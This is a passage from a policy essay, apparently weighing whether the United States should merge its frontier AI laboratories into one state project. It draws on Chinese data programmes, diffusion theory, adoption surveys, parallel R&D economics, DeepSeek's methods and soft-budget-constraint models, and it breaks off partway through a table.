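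Extra data explains only part of the growth. Over the same three years, companies with data-scarce contracts added about 5.8 commercial products beyond the industry trend, while those with data-rich contracts added about 7.7. Some of the growth the two groups shared may have come from the contracts' money and prestige, and some from companies that were already expanding.

The result held up well in the economists' checks. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The estimate barely changed when they allowed for each company's age, funding and earlier output, or for the contract's value. The result also held when they included only companies working outside their home province, which makes local political connections a less likely explanation.

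The study's design is stronger than its measurements. It uses camera density as a proxy for the data a company received, and the number of software releases is a poor guide to their quality. The program that sorted software by type of customer agreed with human labels about 72 per cent of the time. If its errors affected both groups equally, they would be more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

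State demand, like state data, seems to help AI development. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest led Chinese officials to buy more facial recognition technology, and they argue that such purchases stimulate innovation well beyond policing.

Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case for sharing government data, because private companies have no good substitute for a city's street cameras. In Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's model, the benefit of government data can fall to zero when companies can use private data instead. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) concluded that institutional and technical obstacles were still hindering the flow of data from government to companies in other sectors in China.

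### China's data programmes

Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data. Getting them to share it has been slow. Hoffman (2026) recounts in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that a 2015 plan already aimed for data to be "physically distributed but logically centralized", meaning each agency would keep its own files but others could find and use them. The first data exchange, a state-supervised marketplace for datasets, opened in Guiyang in 2014.

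Beijing created the National Data Administration in 2023, under its main economic planning agency, to coordinate this work. In October 2026 it added a state-owned company, the National Data Group, with 30 billion yuan of registered capital. The owners include the three big telecoms operators and the two national grid companies. Stokols (2026), in *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团*, describes the company as an attempt to consolidate scattered local exchanges and provincial data firms, which some people thought were doing little to spread the use of public data. A scholar quoted in Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (2026) expected the company to break down "data silos". So more than a decade after the 2015 plan, the Chinese state was still trying to put data it already owned to use.

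The programmes have grown quickly by official counts. Officials counted 35,000 "high-quality datasets" in June 2025 and more than 100,000 by the end of that year, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Gulf Daily News (2026) reported over 126,000 by August 2026, with a volume of 1,815 petabytes. That is more than four times the June 2025 volume.

However, the volume of a data stock is a poor guide to what a language model can learn from it. Meituan's LongCat, the large model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips, used 35 trillion tokens of training data, or 0.14 petabytes of text at about four bytes a token. The official stock is roughly 13,000 times larger, so most of it must be video, images, sensor readings and other bulky files.

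The datasets officials highlight are mostly industrial. In 2025, 26 government departments jointly picked 104 exemplary cases. Jiangsu province's included a dataset for inspecting power plants and another of public credit files, according to the provincial government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025). A plan issued in June 2026 covers 19 sectors, from farming to public security, and five newer fields that include robots and self-driving cars. Such data could be very useful to a factory or a robot maker, but its value to a laboratory trying to build a better general-purpose model is much less clear.

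China also subsidises and organises labelling, the work of marking up data so that a model can learn from it. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) put the labelling workforce in the first seven pilot cities at about 140,000. MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026) reports that the government has since added 32 cities to the pilot programme.

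A large workforce suited the older kind of labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs, but officials accept that the need has changed. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, they said that model companies used to ask whether data existed and now ask whether it is the right data, and whether it is good enough and plentiful enough (邱, 2026, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*). Officials want specialists to do much more of the work. The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) proposed certifying and registering expert labellers, and warned local governments against following trends and building redundant projects.

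The results published so far are mostly counts. The Henan government's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026) reports 760 typical "application scenarios" for data against a target of 300. That count doesn't measure whether any model improved, which is the comparison Beraja and his colleagues made for facial recognition.

### What frontier models learn from

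The makers of frontier models draw on several kinds of material, and governments have very different amounts of power over them.

| Material | Usual source | What a government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and books | Websites, publishers, scanned books | Legal permission to copy; access to closed platforms |
| Code | Public repositories, companies' own software | Government code; access to private code |
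| Expert-written tasks | Specialists whom laboratories pay | Money, training and its own specialists |
| Synthetic data | Other AI models | Compute |
| Automatically checked problems | Mathematics with known answers, programs with tests, simulated workplaces | Compute; engineers to build the tests |
| Records and measurements | Ministries, hospitals, research laboratories, cameras | The data itself |

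Governments have the most control over the last row, which matters least for language models. In the other rows, they mainly supply money, compute or legal permission.

Chinese made up 5.2 per cent of Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, while English made up 43.2 per cent, according to Table.Media's *AI* (2024). Chinese laboratories can train on English pages too, which reduces the handicap of having less Chinese text. Much Chinese writing also sits inside closed apps such as Tencent's WeChat, where outside developers cannot collect it. Beijing could order Tencent to share that text with other laboratories, though Tencent would presumably resist. A national project could then use data that other Chinese companies lack today.

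Censorship, however, restricts the data that developers can use. Under standards that Hoffman describes, an official high-quality dataset must have a "correct" viewpoint and contain nothing that violates "socialist core values". Under an earlier technical standard, from 2024, developers were to reject any source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it was illegal or harmful. Checking takes time, and the rules presumably reduce the material available on history and politics. They hardly affect mathematics, programming or natural science, which make up most of the tests that researchers use to measure the American lead, so censorship probably does little to lower Chinese models' scores on those tests.

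Copyright is a bigger concern for American companies. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling does not bind other courts, so American developers still face some legal risk. China's rules also require developers to respect intellectual property, but the National Data Administration's draft would "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use".

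A government-backed American project would have an unusual advantage in using copyrighted data. Under federal law, if the government or a contractor acting with its consent uses a copyrighted work, the owner can sue for compensation but cannot get a court to stop the use. This advantage does not depend on a merger, because the government could extend the same protection to several competing contractors, or Congress could change the law for everyone.

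Expert-written tasks depend on money and skill. A laboratory might pay a tax lawyer to write a difficult case and the rules for marking an answer. China has many engineers and scientists, and they usually cost less to hire than in America. Yet its commercial data industry seems weak. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert as observing that the industry's quality was relatively poor, so Chinese laboratories were often better off building their own data. Their researchers were spending significant time making training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. That account is second-hand, but it fits what officials said in Xiamen. State money for specialists could help, though American laboratories have far more revenue to spend on them.

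A chip shortage also limits the use of synthetic data and automatically checked problems, because both require compute. If a model in reinforcement learning solves a programming problem once in a hundred tries, each useful example takes the compute of about a hundred attempts. A government that orders more of this data therefore has to find more chips. Distillation from American models avoids some of this computation, which is one reason Chinese developers value it.

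A merger would give the United States one clear gain in data, because several laboratories can use the same dataset at once, which they cannot do with a chip. If five laboratories each pay for similar medical questions and practice environments, a single project could pool what they have and pay only once for new material. The size of the gain is unknown because there are no public figures on how much the laboratories' purchases overlap. Laboratories could get part of the gain without merging by buying data jointly, but a company that considers its training data a competitive advantage has little reason to agree.

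The federal government's scientific data could help most with specialised models. The best-known precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that American agencies help to fund and that scientists had been filling for half a century. DeepMind could use the archive without a merger or a government order.

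The national laboratories also hold unpublished results from experiments and simulations, some of them secret, and the Genesis Mission is meant to use more of this data. The Department of Veterans Affairs has medical records for millions of patients, subject to privacy law. Such collections might speed up research on materials, fusion or disease, but they would probably do much less to improve a model's general ability to reason or write software. Agencies can also open them to several companies as easily as to one.

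### The argument that diffusion matters most

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that the spread of AI through an economy matters more than which country invents the best model. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that improve work in many industries. These gains take decades and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely. Ding credits much of this spread to education that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt the technology to each industry.

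Ding tests this against three historical cases. One is Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution, where he puts more weight on the gradual spread of machinery through the economy than on a common explanation, Britain's lead in new industries such as cotton. In his account, a large supply of skilled mechanics helped machinery spread in Britain, at a time when France had excellent elite scientists and engineers.

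In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. The third case is Japan, which took a large share of the markets for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s. It did not overtake the United States, although many Americans expected it to. Ding attributes this to the faster spread of computers through American businesses and to universities' success in training people to use them.

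If he is right, a merger that gained a few months at the frontier but slowed adoption would do more harm than good. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) makes a version of his argument. It describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on cheap, "good enough" ones used everywhere. The bank cites estimates that worldwide downloads of Chinese and American models reached parity in 2025. It also argues that each deployment produces data and feedback that strengthen the next model.

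That last step is weaker for open-weight models than the bank suggests. When a company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees none of the conversations. The model's popularity then spreads Chinese technology and technical standards but gives the developer little data to train on.

AI could also break the historical pattern because AI models, unlike steam engines, already help with the research that improves them. The most important user may therefore be the laboratory that built the model, which can adopt it in a day.

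Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country leads its rival by eight months when its model becomes good enough to double the pace of AI research. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 16 months at the old pace. The gap in ability has doubled, although the rival is still only eight months behind by the calendar. This result does not depend on how many shops and factories use AI, so anyone who expects this kind of feedback soon has a good reason to set Ding's cases aside.

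The atomic bomb also fits his argument poorly, because it changed the balance of power at once, without spreading through the economy. A model that could disable an enemy's computer networks might do the same.

Ding's view still has some force against these objections. Faster research needs more experiments, experiments need chips, and revenue from customers helps to buy them. Most military uses also require soldiers and commanders who know how to work with the system. The disagreement depends largely on how long the race lasts. Invention probably matters more if it ends within two or three years, but over ten or twenty years, three cases in which the widest adopter came out ahead deserve real weight, despite the small number.

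### AI Plus and measured use

Chinese policy appears consistent with Ding's views, but he has been sceptical about China's record. In earlier work he argued that observers overrate the country because they count its inventions and overlook how slowly new technology spreads through its economy. The government seems to share some of his concern about slow adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced AI Plus, a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main target is for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The South China Morning Post's *With a global AI data shortage looming, China boosts its own supply* (2026) presents the June 2026 dataset plan as support for this programme.

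The 70 per cent target combines devices with software, and the guideline did not specify how officials would calculate it. A new phone with an AI assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant. To meet a target, local officials can also install systems that nobody needs. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, many Chinese city governments and hospitals rushed to install its models. This shows that public bodies in China can move quickly, but not that they use the models regularly.

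Available measures of actual use do not count the same thing in both countries:

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People in China who use generative AI, from the official internet survey | June 2025 | 515 million, or 36.5 per cent of the population |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI, from a survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming | August 2025 | 54.6 per cent |
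| American businesses that use AI in any business function, from the Census Bureau | Summer 2026 | About 22 per cent |

The first two figures are the most comparable, and they do not suggest that China was ahead. The Chinese figure covers the whole population, including small children and the very old, so it understates use among working-age people. Neither figure distinguishes someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from someone who has reorganised a job around it.

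The Census Bureau's figure is lower than the others because the bureau asks only whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks, and it counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each. Large companies use AI more than small ones, so the share of Americans who work for a business that uses AI is higher than the bureau's figure. That figure rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with the question unchanged. Figures before late 2025 are lower partly because the question then covered only the production of goods and services.

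China publishes no close equivalent, and private surveys are an unreliable substitute. In 2024 the software company SAS reported that 83 per cent of Chinese decision-makers said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of Americans, but 24 per cent of the Americans and 19 per cent of the Chinese said they had fully implemented it. Which country leads therefore depends on how use is defined, and respondents to such surveys are not a random sample of businesses. The evidence does not show that state direction has given China a lead in adoption, though it is too early to rule out that AI Plus will produce one, since its first deadline is in 2027.

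### What one project would do to adoption

An American business that dislikes OpenAI's prices can switch to Anthropic or Google. If the three companies merged, it would lose that option, and the merged company would have less reason to cut prices or build products for small industries. Congress could regulate the price, as it does for some other monopolies, but a regulator would find it hard to make the company develop a useful tool for dentists.

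Secrecy could do more damage by pushing American businesses towards Chinese technology. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If a single project held back each new model for longer than that, the best model available to American businesses might be Chinese. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American companies could download them unless Washington banned their use. Seven months is only a rough limit, because withholding models would also deprive Chinese laboratories of outputs to copy, which might lengthen their lag.

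In return, the project would have a guaranteed customer. Government orders can support a technology in its early years, and Beraja and his colleagues found that Chinese police contracts were associated with more commercial software as well as more police software. But the companies with those contracts could still sell to shops and offices and reuse what they had learned. A secret project that could not reuse its work commercially would take on the burden of serving the state without the spillover that made the Chinese contracts productive.

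The federal government also employs only about 2 per cent of American workers, counting roughly two million civilian staff, excluding the postal service, and 1.3 million active-duty troops. Even if all of them used the project's model daily, that would not make up for modestly slower adoption among private employers.

Those numbers understate the importance of military use. A government-directed project could design models for classified networks from the start and train them on intelligence that no company may see. It also could not refuse a military use that a private supplier might object to. For someone who mainly fears a war over Taiwan, these are serious advantages, even if the wider economy would adopt AI more slowly. But the Pentagon can get some of these advantages by contract. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it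 can compare their models and switch suppliers if one falls behind.

Hadshar and Davidson's compromise, in which a central project trains the model and private companies sell it, would protect adoption better than a fully secret project. Businesses could still choose among sellers, and some sellers would compete to serve small industries. But all of them would depend on the same supplier for the underlying model, and its officials would decide when to release it and what to charge.

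## One research programme or several

When nobody knows which idea will work, a country with five research programmes has five chances of finding a good one. A merged project would lose that variety unless its managers kept several lines of research going, but it would have far more compute for whichever line it chose. Rough numbers from recent models suggest that the variety and the extra compute are worth about the same, so the outcome depends mainly on how well the project would choose among its own ideas.

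### Why duplicate effort can pay

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) examines when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs of the same weapon. Nelson published a fuller analysis in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells Nelson's main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build any number of prototypes but finishes only one aircraft, choosing a good design if the tests reveal one.

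With n prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost C, in millions of dollars, and the expected time T, in months, are then

C = 10n + 50(1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 100 × 0.6ⁿ

T = 20 + 20(1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

The last two columns of the table add a charge for each month that the Air Force has to wait.

| Prototypes | Cost ($m) | Months | Total if a month costs $1m | Total if a month costs $5m |
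|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 58.0 | 148 | 380 |
| 2 | 88 | 50.8 | 139 | 342 |
| 3 | 91 | 46.5 | 137 | 323 |
| 4 | 96 | 43.9 | 140 | 316 |
| 5 | 104 | 42.3 | 146 | 316 |

The second prototype saves more money than it costs, while further ones add cost but save time. Nelson put the cost of delay at $1 million a month, which makes three prototypes the best choice. At $5 million, four or five are best, so a government that fears losing a race should want more duplication than one that is in no hurry. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. Building up to three this way would cost only $80.4 million on average, but would take 65.7 months.

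Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". He thought parallel work suited cases where the advance sought is large, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI research meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for small experiments, not for the largest training runs.

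However, the Air Force in Nelson's analysis is a single buyer that pays for every prototype and then chooses among them. His analysis supports pursuing several approaches, but one organisation could run them all.

### The bomb project's parallel routes

In May 1942 the Manhattan Project's planners were backing five ways to make material for a bomb at once, three for enriching uranium and two for producing plutonium, and they expected each to cost about $100 million. Scherer counts four that went on to production. The planners could not have picked the best method in advance, because their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. At the end of 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites for enriching uranium, but officials cancelled its plant less than a year later.

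The project also benefited from work it did not control. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing another enrichment method, thermal diffusion, for the Navy. The Army's project adopted it only in 1944, when its own plants were running late, and used it to supply those plants with partly enriched uranium.

The change of weapon design that year is better evidence for central control. The laboratory at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun. In the spring of 1944 its physicists found that plutonium made in reactors emits too many stray neutrons, so the bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the plutonium reacted. The laboratory dropped the plutonium gun in July, and within weeks its director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the staff around implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. A small group had been studying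 implosion since 1943, and the laboratory tested a working device in July 1945. Competing companies could hardly have moved so many people from one design to another that fast.

An AI project could copy this arrangement, but with two handicaps. The bomb project had enough money to fund several routes at full scale, whereas every extra line of AI research takes scarce chips from the others. Success is also harder to measure in AI than it was in the bomb project, where staff could weigh the uranium a plant produced. Scherer also points out that one organisation's parallel trials may resemble one another because it favours certain broad approaches.

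### Who can say yes

A single project might also turn down too many good ideas. Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible reviewers in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; journal version 1986). In a hierarchy, an idea needs approval from every level. In a polyarchy, any one of several bodies can approve an idea, so an idea that one rejects can go to another. If each reviewer approves an idea with probability p, two reviewers in a hierarchy accept it with probability p², and two in a polyarchy accept it with probability p(2 − p).

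Suppose a reviewer approves 60 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones:

| | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 36 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Polyarchy | 84 per cent | 36 per cent |

If one idea in five is good, the polyarchy does better whenever a good idea gains more than about 2.7 times what a bad one loses. Research usually meets that condition, because a failed experiment wastes some compute while a rare success can change the field. Scherer cites samples in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the profits. But a hierarchy's caution would be valuable in deciding whether to release a model that may be dangerous, because one wrong approval could do more harm than many wrong refusals.

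These figures assume that reviewers keep the same standards in both systems. Sah and Stiglitz also considered reviewers who adjust their standards. Companies in a polyarchy then become stricter, because they know that some of the ideas they see have already been rejected elsewhere. In one case they solved in full, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half of the ideas were good, as seems true of research. This result depends on special assumptions about how reviewers make mistakes.

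American AI already works partly like a polyarchy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a company where they could follow their own research plans. In a merged project, researchers who disagreed with its plans would have nowhere comparable to go in the United States.

### A worked example

A simple model can compare the lost variety with the pooled chips. Five equal laboratories each draw one approach, and the quality of approaches follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. On average, the best of five draws is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A merged laboratory draws only one approach but gives it five times the compute. If each unit of the natural logarithm of compute raises quality by b, the extra compute is worth b × ln(5), or 1.61b. Merging therefore wins when

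1.61b > 1.16s

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide data for estimating both numbers. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of release period, developer and individual model. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which makes b about 0.34. Among models from the main developers, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to get the same score. If efficiency follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, s is about 0.50.

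The gain from merging is then 0.55 and the gain from variety is 0.58. Having the best of five approaches is equivalent to having 5.4 times the compute of one laboratory, while merging provides five times as much. This difference is far too small to be meaningful, given how rough the inputs are.

The estimate of s is probably too high. It includes errors in the compute figures, and it counts a specialised model as inefficient if it does badly on a general exam. Laboratories also copy one another, so their approaches are not independent. If half of the variation in quality were shared by all five, the best of five would be worth only 3.3 times the compute, and merging would clearly be better.

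The model also understates the case for a merged project, which could split its resources among several approaches. The next table uses the same b and s and again treats the approaches as independent.

| Arrangement | Worth, as a multiple of one laboratory's compute |
|---|---|
| One project with one approach | 5.0 |
| Five separate laboratories | 5.4 |
| One project that splits its compute between two or three approaches | 5.7 |
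| One project that tests five approaches at no cost, then gives the best one everything | 27 |

The last row is an upper limit that no real project could reach. If r is the correlation between an approach's results in small trials and at full size, the value falls to 5 × 5.4ʳ, reduced in proportion to the compute the trials use. With r at 0.2 and trials that use almost no compute, the project is worth 7.0 laboratories, still more than separate companies. If the trials used half the compute, it would be worth 3.5, less than separate companies. A merger's advantage therefore depends on whether small trials can identify the best approach without using much compute, and on whether the people in charge follow the results.

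### How much comes from scale and how much from ideas

Small experiments may miss the most important ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of several designs to see where past gains in efficiency came from. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach the best level they compared. Most of the other changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and by about as much at every size.

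Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and attributed 88 per cent of the improvement they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. The exact share deserves little weight, because the largest of their experiments was thousands of times smaller than those runs. But if the general pattern holds, a merged project's extra compute would help it recognise big ideas as well as exploit them, and rejecting one big idea could slow progress more than rejecting dozens of small ones.

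*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute, they might have found other methods that worked better at small sizes.

Some improvements in data need less variety between organisations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the gain from data came from filtering web pages more carefully, which a single laboratory can do by trying many filters and keeping the best. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, though, and Patel and Han think careful filtering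 may matter less for large models.

At the frontier, compute has mattered most. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of the best model's score in their first period to scale, and 88 per cent in their last. But they estimate that the later model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest run that Berg and Ho knew of later in 2025. With that estimate, scale accounts for more than the entire 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models. If the true figure was no higher than Berg and Ho's, scale would account for about 2.1 points. Scale remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues removed the models with the least certain compute estimates.

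Their data also exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a common scale, on which the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.77, its much larger successor GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, and the reasoning model o1 scored 2.28. Reasoning therefore raised the score more than extra size did. OpenAI pursued both at once, which shows that a single laboratory can pursue more than one approach.

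Estimates of the pace of new methods are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. It also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, expects new ideas to matter more from now on. He sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with another age of research beginning in 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His company is far smaller than the leading laboratories, so he has an interest in this being true. If he is right, s will rise relative to b, strengthening the case for several programmes.

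### Where the main methods came from

The most important methods came from several organisations, and rivals usually reproduced them within about a year.

| Method | First developer | A rival's public version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Balanced growth of model and data | DeepMind, March 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
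| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Compressed attention memory | DeepSeek's V2, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |

Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI bet more heavily on training ever larger ones to predict text. If Google had been the country's only laboratory, that bet would have needed Google's approval. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published a rule for dividing extra compute between larger models and more data, but it gave too much to larger models. DeepMind corrected the rule two years later, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction, the second row of the table, made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 levels of compute. A single project might have found its own error, but an independent team had more reason to question the rule.

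OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, yet that method spread fastest. Knowing that something works tells rivals where to look, and some may already have been looking. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued more generally in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that when a problem is "in the air", its possible solutions usually are too. The delays in the table are only rough guides, because a company may use a method long before it releases a model.

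Fast copying weakens the arguments both for and against centralising. Five laboratories that copy each other provide fewer than five independent chances, but a merger would also gain less by sharing secrets, since rivals already learn most of them within months. Some knowledge stays private. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists proprietary data, secret algorithms and methods that work only with one company's own systems. A merger could combine these, but their benefits would overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one by one, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

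### DeepSeek's methods and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a laboratory that achieved more with less compute. Its V3 model from December 2024 is a mixture of experts, like Kimi K3, and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which the standard rule of thumb converts to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

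Other methods saved memory and time. A model normally stores data on all the text it has processed so far, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention design compresses this data. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, and its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication between chips.

R1 used a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

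Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Earlier methods generally trained a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

The management of traffic between chips is the clearest sign that scarcity shaped this work, because DeepSeek was using H800s, which have slower links. The other methods are weaker evidence, since Google's researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017 and every laboratory saves money by using less memory. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, but their coefficients imply about six times for Google and ten for OpenAI, so their figures don't show that DeepSeek was unusually efficient. The margins of error are wide, and the sample leaves out R1. In a separate estimate for larger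 models, DeepSeek and Google are about equal.

Liang's complaint about the chip bans suggests that they did not help his company overall. A shortage of chips may well have led DeepSeek to some useful inventions. But DeepSeek published them, so American laboratories could use the same methods on far more chips. A merged American project could do so too, as long as Chinese laboratories kept publishing.

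### The best management or the average one

Laboratories differ partly because of how their managers run them. A project's pace depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, which failed run to investigate and when to give up on an idea. With five laboratories, the country advances as fast as the best-run one. A merged project has only one management team, which may not be the best of the five.

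The developer effects in the study by Mertens and colleagues give a rough idea of how much management matters, since they capture it along with talent and private data. Across OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the most efficient developer got 1.6 times as much from its compute as the average in the full sample. In the estimate for larger models, the figure was 4.4, still slightly below the fivefold increase in compute from pooling. Ho and colleagues' results also suggest that the loss from average management would be modest. Their ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 of one another, or a little over four months of progress. A project with average management would therefore lose perhaps two months compared with the best, while pooling compute might gain it five or six.

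But these figures describe managers who face competition. A merged project's managers would not, and they could be worse than any of the five are today. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. Leaders there have more authority, so very capable ones do more good and incapable ones do more harm, partly by appointing other poor managers. A government could reduce the risk by giving the project to the best existing team, but it would also need a way to notice when that team had stopped being the best. At present, customers and investors help to show this by moving their money to a rival.

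Forethought points out that teams could compete inside a single project. If each had its own compute and could choose its own methods, the project would keep much of the variety and could still reassign people, as Oppenheimer did. But all the teams would depend on the same director for their chips, so an idea the director disliked might never get a serious test.

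## The record of state-led technology programmes

Governments have run large technology programmes both well and badly, sometimes in the same country and decade. Most of the clear successes relied on settled science and had a target that people could recognise when they reached it. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. A country that is catching up meets them better than the leader does, because the leader has shown that its target is possible. The record therefore supports the objection to merging, though less directly than a tally of state failures would.

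### Why a single funder keeps paying

A merged project would probably depend on one funder, the government. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the main danger of this the soft budget constraint. When a funder cannot commit to stopping a failing project, the project's managers expect more money and plan accordingly. Kornai described the problem in the late 1970s, after studying how socialist planners rescued loss-making factories.

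Even a sensible and honest funder can end up continuing to fund a project that loses money. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, explain why with a model that Mathias Dewatripont and Maskin published in 1995. Suppose a slow project costs 1 unit a year for two years and then returns 1.5. No funder would knowingly start it, because it loses 0.5. But the funder discovers that the project is slow only after paying for the first year. Stopping then would lose 1, while paying for the second year would lose only 0.5 in total, so the funder pays again. Managers who foresee this will propose slow projects.

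Now suppose there are two lenders, and neither can afford both years. The first would have to share the final return with the second, so it has less reason to supervise the project carefully. The second cannot see how carefully the first supervised it. If weaker supervision cuts the expected return from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will pay for the second year, and managers with slow projects won't apply. Several lenders do better here because they find it hard to cooperate on a rescue, even if none has better judgement than the single lender.

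Maskin and Xu add that the problem gets worse if the funder is a government that also cares about jobs. A national AI project with sites in many congressional districts would have this weakness.

### Qian and Xu's model

A funder that knows it will be unable to stop failing projects later can try to avoid starting them. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) analyses the drawbacks of this approach.

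The model has several stages, illustrated here with invented numbers. Research on a new idea costs 1. The innovator then learns whether the idea will be cheap or expensive to develop, but the funder does not find out yet. Development costs another 9. At that point a cheap project is finished and returns 14 on average, allowing for the chance of failure. An expensive project costs a further 12 to finish and returns the same average of 14.

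A cheap project gains 4 and an expensive one loses 8. But once the funder has spent the first 10, paying another 12 for a return of 14 looks worthwhile. The innovator benefits personally from finishing, so if they expect a rescue, they keep quiet and carry on. If a rescue is unlikely, they give up after the research stage and the funder loses only 1.

A funder can also ask a panel of experts to screen proposals in advance. Suppose that half of all proposals are cheap. A panel that knows the field well approves 90 per cent of the cheap ones and 10 per cent of the expensive ones. A panel that knows little approves 60 and 40 per cent. The average gain for each proposal is then:

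| | No panel | Well-informed panel | Poorly informed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
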